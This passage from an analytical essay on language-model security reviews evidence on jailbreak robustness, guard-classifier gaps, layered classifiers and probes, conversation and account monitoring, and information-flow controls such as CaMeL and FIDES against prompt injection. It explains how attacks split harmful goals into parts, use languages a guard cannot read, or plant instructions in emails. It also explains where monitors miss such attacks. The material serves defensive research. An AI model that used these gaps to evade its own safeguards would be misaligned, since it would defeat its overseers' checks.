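In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of text, which the attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, the model looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these tests, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

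Some attacks at first became more successful as o1-mini did more reasoning. For example, one attacker filled the marked section with examples in which the answer was seven times too large. With very little reasoning, o1-mini did not follow the pattern, probably because it could not work it out. With somewhat more, it followed the pattern more often, and with more still, it ignored it. Both predictions were therefore right at different points, because the model first became able to run the attacker's program and then to reject it. Similarly, Huang, Li and Tang found in 2025 that some encoding-based jailbreaks worked better on stronger models.

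Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers produced 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
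| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers had to do roughly twice as much work when the model reasoned the most, a much smaller improvement than in the maths tests, where resistance became nearly perfect. Reasoning also did little to stop an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker often removed the obvious bad intent and asked for information with both good and bad uses, which OpenAI's policies might allow the model to provide. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between those policies and the test's scoring. Reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule but cannot settle what the rule should be, and Fable 5's repair of flawed code raised a similar problem.

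Extra reasoning may help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that process images as well as text. Reasoning greatly improved robustness in models that were already robust enough, for example from adversarial training. The paper hypothesises that reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the training data, because the model can then apply its safety rules to new combinations of those components. If so, recognising a harmful combination depends on safety training as well as intelligence.

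### How long experts need

Laboratory experiments can separate these influences, but most use older models without the other safeguards of a commercial product. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of testing commercial products. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and it measured robustness by how long its experts needed to find one.

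Testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on one system. On another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours because they had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute attributes such progress to better safety training, classifiers and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

It did not find strong evidence that capability by itself makes models more robust. It compared models' resistance to attack in a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, said in a talk that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). But the difference was small compared with the fortyfold increase in expert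 time between the two systems.

Comparisons within a single model are even clearer, because its capability is the same. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful content. The developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Davies called the time experts take a rough measure, and expects attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve.

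Leading systems also differed widely in tests from July 2026. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost to jailbreak four of them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests.

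Newer models have done well in some jailbreak tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable, but OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%.

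Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also ran a public contest in November 2026. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts, if the attempts are independent. One success is far from a universal jailbreak, but these results do not suggest that the best models are immune to jailbreaks.

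Together, the measurements weakly favour recognition over the instruction-set prediction. More capable models are often somewhat harder to jailbreak, but developers' work on safeguards seems to matter much more than capability. None of these studies varied the number of steps in a jailbreak while holding safety training fixed, which would be the most direct test of whether new abilities help attackers.

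### Harder to break, but more harmful when broken

A more robust model can still be more dangerous if each successful jailbreak does more harm. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). At this level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

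In OpenAI's cyber tests, the share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41% with the older model to 8.5% with Astra, a drop by a factor of almost five. If each unrefused request counts as a success and the other safeguards stay the same, the expected harm per attempt falls only if a success with Astra does less than about five times as much harm as one with the older model. Nobody has measured that ratio. OpenAI also strengthened its other safeguards, so the refusal rates alone cannot show whether overall risk rose or fell.

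The same applies to biology. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model's score leaves out questions it refused, so it shows roughly what someone might gain by getting past the safeguards. A jailbreak of a much weaker model might be easier to find but offer little that an expert does not already know.

Severity scales such as Anthropic's draft are designed to account for this by factoring in how much capability a jailbreak provides. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. On such a scale, the same prompt could be rated more severe when it works on a more capable model.

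### When the guard understands less than the model

A more capable model can also make a system easier to jailbreak if it can interpret inputs that the system's classifiers can't. Security researchers call it a parser differential when two programs interpret the same input differently, as OpenSSL and Firefox did with security certificates that listed several names. If one program checks the input and another acts on it, an attacker can look for an input that the first treats as harmless but the second interprets differently.

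A classifier and the language model it guards can differ in the same way. Let G(x) be what the guard takes a text x to mean, M(x) what the main model takes it to mean, and F the set of forbidden meanings. The guard misses an attack when:

G(x) ∉ F and M(x) ∈ F

Suppose the guard understands 40 languages and the main model understands 60. A request in any of the other 20 may pass the guard and still get a competent answer. If an upgraded model understands 80 languages and the guard stays the same, the number without a working guard doubles to 40. The UK AI Security Institute cites this kind of mismatch, in a language or an encoding, as a reason more capable systems may sometimes be easier to attack.

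The guard may also be able to read a request but fail to recognise that it is harmful, because it lacks the scientific knowledge to identify a dangerous procedure or cannot connect details that are far apart in a long conversation. Ball and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme case, in which the filter has much less computing power than the model. Mismatched generalisation is a similar problem inside a single model, whose refusal training may not cover everything it has learned to read.

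The instruction-set prediction applies most strongly when the main model has abilities that its guard lacks. Attackers can use those abilities to get requests past the guard, even if the main model is better than its predecessor at recognising harm. Whether the whole system becomes safer then depends on whether the main model refuses the requests that the guard misses.

Small classifiers are attractive because they use less compute to check large numbers of messages, but they are likely to misread some inputs that the main model can interpret. A high score on plainly worded harmful requests is little evidence that a classifier lacks this weakness. Developers need to test the classifier on inputs that the main model can interpret and the classifier may not, and to repeat the test whenever they upgrade the main model.

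They could also block text the guard cannot interpret, similar to the LangSec recommendation to reject input that does not fit a simple grammar. This would close part of the gap but also shut out honest users who write in less common languages or work with unusual file formats. A guard can also misread text without any sign of the error.

A larger guard would interpret more messages correctly, and Howe and colleagues' results suggest that it would also learn more from each adversarial example. But a guard as large as the main model could roughly double the compute needed to process a message. A probe on the main model's activations needs much less compute, and it uses the main model's own interpretation of the text instead of relying on a second model's.

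## Defences that take composition into account

A filter that checks one request at a time can pass every part of an attack and fail to detect what the parts produce together. Developers can apply several safeguards to the same exchange, monitor what a person does over many exchanges, or limit what a model can do with text from people it should not obey. Each approach has a counterpart in ordinary computer security.

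### Layered safeguards

A modern operating system combines non-executable memory, address randomisation and stack cookies, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Developers of language models do the same with refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. Sharma and colleagues compare this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters only if it lines up with holes in the rest.

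The benefit depends on how often the holes line up:

P(both layers miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second layer misses 1% of the attacks that get past the first, so together they let through 0.01%. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, they let through 1%, and the second layer adds nothing. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their misses means the pair lets through about 0.11%, eleven times as much as independent layers would.

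Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each try has a 1% chance of getting past a single layer of defence, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A second, independent layer that also lets through 1% of tries lowers the chance per try to 0.01%, so the attacker needs 10,000 tries for the same overall chance. This increase helps most if the developer notices the attempts before one succeeds. The calculation probably overstates the protection, because attackers learn from failed attempts and have to find a universal jailbreak only once.

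Layers can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. In the contest that tested Anthropic's early classifiers, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

This kind of layering is weakest against attacks composed across several requests. If someone asks only permitted questions, every classifier that judges one exchange at a time should let each question through. The classifiers then all miss the same attacks, so adding more of them would not help.

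### Judging the answer together with the question

Composition within a prompt is easier to detect, because the pieces and the result appear in the same exchange. Anthropic's first system split that exchange between two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had exposed weaknesses in both. The input classifier could miss a request scattered in pieces through a longer prompt for the model to reassemble. The output classifier could miss an answer that made sense only alongside the prompt, which is a kind of parser differential.

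These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find variants that do less damage to the answers.

The successor uses an "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt and then checks the answer in light of the prompt while the model is writing it. Scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them. This classifier alone needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so the team made two further changes:

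1. **A cascade.** A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to block.
2. **A probe.** A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations, replaces the small classifier. On a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

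In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe is useful partly because it makes different mistakes from external classifiers. On attacks from earlier tests, its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

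In a cascade, the larger classifier never receives an exchange that the first stage passes, so the miss rates add up instead of multiplying as they would across independent layers. If the first stage misses 0.5% of attacks and the second misses 1% of the rest, the cascade misses about 1.5%. The purpose of a cascade is to save compute. To avoid losing protection, a developer has to make the first stage very sensitive and let the second stage filter out the false alarms.

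Testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute relative to the older pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
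| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe with larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The evidence that the system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it costs less, because the robustness evidence relies on small counts. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could partly be luck.

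Most of the drop in the refusal rate came before the change in design. Anthropic compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in its first paper, but an updated version of the older pair had already reduced it to 0.073%.

Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A contest that ends without one shows that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but they may still exist.

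### Monitoring a conversation

Network security has long dealt with attacks made of ordinary-looking steps. An intrusion detection system records events, so it can raise an alarm over many failed logins followed by a large download, even if neither event would justify an alarm alone. A stateful monitor similarly judges a request to a language model in light of earlier requests.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked like defensive checks. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

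In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and in others, the agent encountered a prompt injection. The table shows three monitors that use the same language model, Gemma 4. The AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

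| What the monitor judges | AUC, split-up requests | Split-up attacks caught at 10% false alarms | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 |
| What all the tasks so far amount to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 |

Seeing the whole conversation helped against requests that had been split into parts. But the monitor that considered what the tasks amounted to together was nearly useless against prompt injection, probably because the user's own tasks were harmless. Judging the agent's actions worked against both kinds of attack.

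The monitors were much worse at flagging harm at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the goal. For split-up requests, even the best monitor's flags were well timed in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Most mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent.

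A false-alarm rate of 10% would overwhelm a busy service. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a million conversations contain 100 attacks. A monitor that caught 95.6% of them would find about 96 and also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations.

The false-alarm rate can also vary greatly with the examples developers use to set the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that flagged all 120 ordinary conversations when its threshold came from one dataset. With thresholds from another dataset, it flagged none of about 1,000 ordinary conversations. A second detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on the version of the calibration data. A low false-alarm rate in one test is therefore weak evidence about the rate on a service with different users.

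### Monitoring an account

A user can start a new conversation for each request, so some monitors track requests across the user's whole account. The simplest monitors keep the last few dozen requests, but suspicious ones then drop out of the record as the user makes other requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model read them together.

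Access to a record of the user's requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model trained specifically to detect such attacks. A model's ability to connect the requests seems to matter as much as having the record. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. The method also relies on each person using a single account.

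### How much harmless answers can give away

Monitors look for signs of misuse. A stricter approach limits what any user can learn, whatever their intentions. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how far a set of answers moves someone towards a forbidden conclusion. If the person gave the correct conclusion a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, then:

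leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

With logarithms to base 2, a rise in the person's confidence in the conclusion from 10% to 90% counts as 2.85 bits of leakage. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.03 bits because the final confidence is still low.

The defender sets a limit, ε, on the expected leakage from any single answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from k answers is then at most:

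kε + D

D accounts for dependence between the answers and is zero if they are independent, given what the person believed at the start. In that case, a total limit of 1 bit over 100 answers allows each answer to leak 0.01 bits.

One way to meet the limit is to give the model's real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise:

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from any one answer)

If this fraction is above 1, the model always answers. But if the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 bits and ε is 0.01, t is 2%, so honest users also get an empty answer 98% of the time, and the model's expected usefulness falls to 2% of what it was.

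Another theorem shows that under any mechanism that meets the limit, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is sufficiently different from the forbidden knowledge. If the forbidden subject is a dangerous virus, the mechanism could greatly restrict what someone developing vaccines can learn, but it may not affect someone studying medieval poetry at all.

The theorems show that the conflict between safety and usefulness does not come only from poor classifiers. But they are hard to apply to a real model, because a developer would need to know what attackers already believe and how much every possible answer could reveal. Total leakage also depends on k, the number of questions, so limiting it does little if the service cannot tell who is asking.

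### Monitoring across accounts and services

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other users.
3. If a request looks suspicious, or enough suspicious requests accumulate in its group, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

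Because the last step is rare, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. When harmless conversations outnumbered attacks by 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55% of attacks. At 10 to 1, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%. Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share is much larger in real services.

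Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its workings. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack in different sessions. Repeated use leaves evidence, which supports the case for rapid response to new jailbreaks. The testers also tried to mislead the monitor through the text it read, a form of prompt injection, and it caught them in 82% of those sessions.

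*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It uses a small model trained to give similar representations to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when their subjects differ. A second model, left unchanged, prevents the system from linking strangers who merely share an interest. TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

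Some attacks leave no evidence a monitor could use. Suppose three accounts each ask a harmless question, but the answers are dangerous when combined. The service's records look the same whether the questions came from three strangers or one person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor with only such records cannot both keep false blocks rare and reliably stop a persistent attacker.

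The proof covers a single service, but its reasoning should also apply when someone collects answers from several companies, each seeing only some of the requests. The companies could pool their records, or require proof of identity so that each could link a person's accounts. Both measures would reduce privacy, and identity checks would also exclude people who cannot or do not want to identify themselves.

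Monitoring reduces users' privacy even without these measures. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A monitor with a longer memory has to store more private conversations, and a false alarm may lead an employee to read them. TwinGate does not use identities but still keeps a history of everyone's requests. This loss of privacy is easiest to justify where a successful attack could do great harm, and much harder to justify for ordinary rule-breaking.

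### Limiting what untrusted text can do

If an AI agent can send email or move money, a developer can restrict its actions without deciding whether each piece of text is malicious. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a design that takes this approach, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025.

CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how they work together. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as web pages and emails, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and passes data between the steps.

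The plan exists before any untrusted text arrives, much as control-flow integrity fixes a program's permitted jumps in advance. This protects the order of the steps but not the data they use. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, an attacker may be able to change the address without changing the plan. The attack on Dullien's linked-list server similarly altered data while the program made only the jumps it was designed to make.

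CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before each tool call. This is information-flow control, which security engineers have also used in web browsers and phones to stop programs from leaking data.

### An email assistant that a message cannot redirect

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. One of their examples is a request to summarise the user's three latest emails and send the summary to a particular person. Suppose that person is the user's manager, and one of the emails tells the assistant to forward private messages to a stranger. The assistant would proceed as follows:

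1. The planning model reads the request and asks for the three emails.
2. The software stores the emails under a name and labels their text untrusted. The planning model sees only the name.
3. An isolated model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes a summary. The software labels the summary untrusted as well.
4. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to the manager.
5. The software checks the labels. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both came from the user, so they are trusted. The body of the message may be untrusted, so the software sends it.

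The malicious email can influence only the isolated model, which cannot send anything or change the recipient. That model might still produce a false or empty summary. A stricter policy could require the outgoing message's body to be trusted too, but then the assistant could not send summaries of untrusted emails.

Labels combine by simple rules. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both:

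{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

A confidentiality policy allows the software to send this text only if every recipient is in the resulting set. The policy would stop private information from reaching a stranger even if an attacker had influenced the decision to send it.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text. If a user asks the assistant to schedule a meeting whenever an email requests one, the plan depends on what the emails contain. FIDES can limit the isolated model's reply to "yes" or "no", so an attacker controls only that one choice. The isolated model then extracts the date and names without showing them to the planning model.

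### Results and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks and prompt injections. An unprotected agent based on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the injected instructions. FIDES carried out 21 when it separated untrusted text but did not enforce its policies. It carried out none when it enforced them, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks, which the researchers inspected and judged not to be real violations.

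The result of zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This allows a clear test of the mechanism, but a company would have to decide which data to trust without knowing the attacks.

The cost was substantial. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
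|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some failures were mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored values. Using o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

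Other failures were by design. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Genuine and forged bills both arrive as untrusted text, so the policy blocks the payment either way. A better model cannot fix this unless the policy changes or there is another way to establish who wrote the file. The developer could ask the user to approve such actions, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of these requests and may approve them without thinking.

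Descriptions of CaMeL are more favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injections while performing comparably on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends it to several cooperating agents, and predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The improvement with o1 fits this prediction, but only for tasks that the policy allows.

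CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), features inherited from Python make a plan difficult to analyse before it runs, which weakens the guarantees about where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that a plan can be checked, and potentially rejected, before the agent starts to carry it out.

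### Why this does not stop jailbreaks

Information-flow control protects against prompt injection because the attacker and the user are different people. The software can detect that an instruction came from an email and withhold the user's authority from it.

In a jailbreak, the user makes the request and receives the answer. FIDES would label the request trusted, and the user is allowed to read the reply. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, so FIDES doesn't check them against a policy. It would therefore let through an answer that explains how to do something dangerous, just as it would a harmless one.

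A stricter policy on replies would not help much, because labels record where data came from, not what it means. A document in a company's files can be labelled with who may read it. Knowledge that a model acquired in training has no such label, and the model may combine many harmless facts into a dangerous answer. A classifier is needed to judge from the answer's content whether it is forbidden.

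The restrictions can still limit the damage from a jailbroken agent. For example, if a policy blocks an agent from making payments above a certain amount, a user cannot get a larger payment by persuading the model. The restrictions work only for actions that the surrounding software controls.

### Which defence comes closest to a proof

Dullien's flat-array server was unexploitable because flipping a bit let an attacker do almost nothing beyond what ordinary requests already allowed. Information-flow control is the defence that comes closest to this property. An attacker may gain complete control of what the isolated model writes, but the policy in the email example still prevents them from choosing the recipient.

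It also has what Dullien requires. The developer specifies both a security property, such as "untrusted text never determines a recipient", and an attacker, who can write anything in an email but cannot alter the software. Costa and colleagues prove a property of this kind for confidentiality, called explicit secrecy. If two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets, the same sequence of tool calls must have the same visible effects on both. Secrets therefore cannot flow directly into anything an outsider can see.

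The proof does not cover what an outsider can infer from the choice of actions. If an assistant accepts invitations only when a private calendar is free, each acceptance reveals something about the calendar, even though the assistant copies nothing from it. Timing can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover inferences from the choice of actions, but rejected it because it would block most tools after an agent had read anything secret.

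Classifiers and monitors have no comparable proof. Anthropic can report how many hours its testers spent without finding a universal jailbreak, but cannot calculate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Glukhov and colleagues proved a leakage limit that would apply to the content of answers, but nobody knows how to measure the quantities it depends on for a real model.

Dullien could prove the flat-array server safe partly because it was only 45 lines long. Information-flow control leaves the language model out of the part that has to be trustworthy. That part consists of the labels, the policies and the software that checks them, which can also be small enough to examine, however large the model is. A proof that a chatbot never gives a forbidden answer would have to cover the model, because the model produces the answer.
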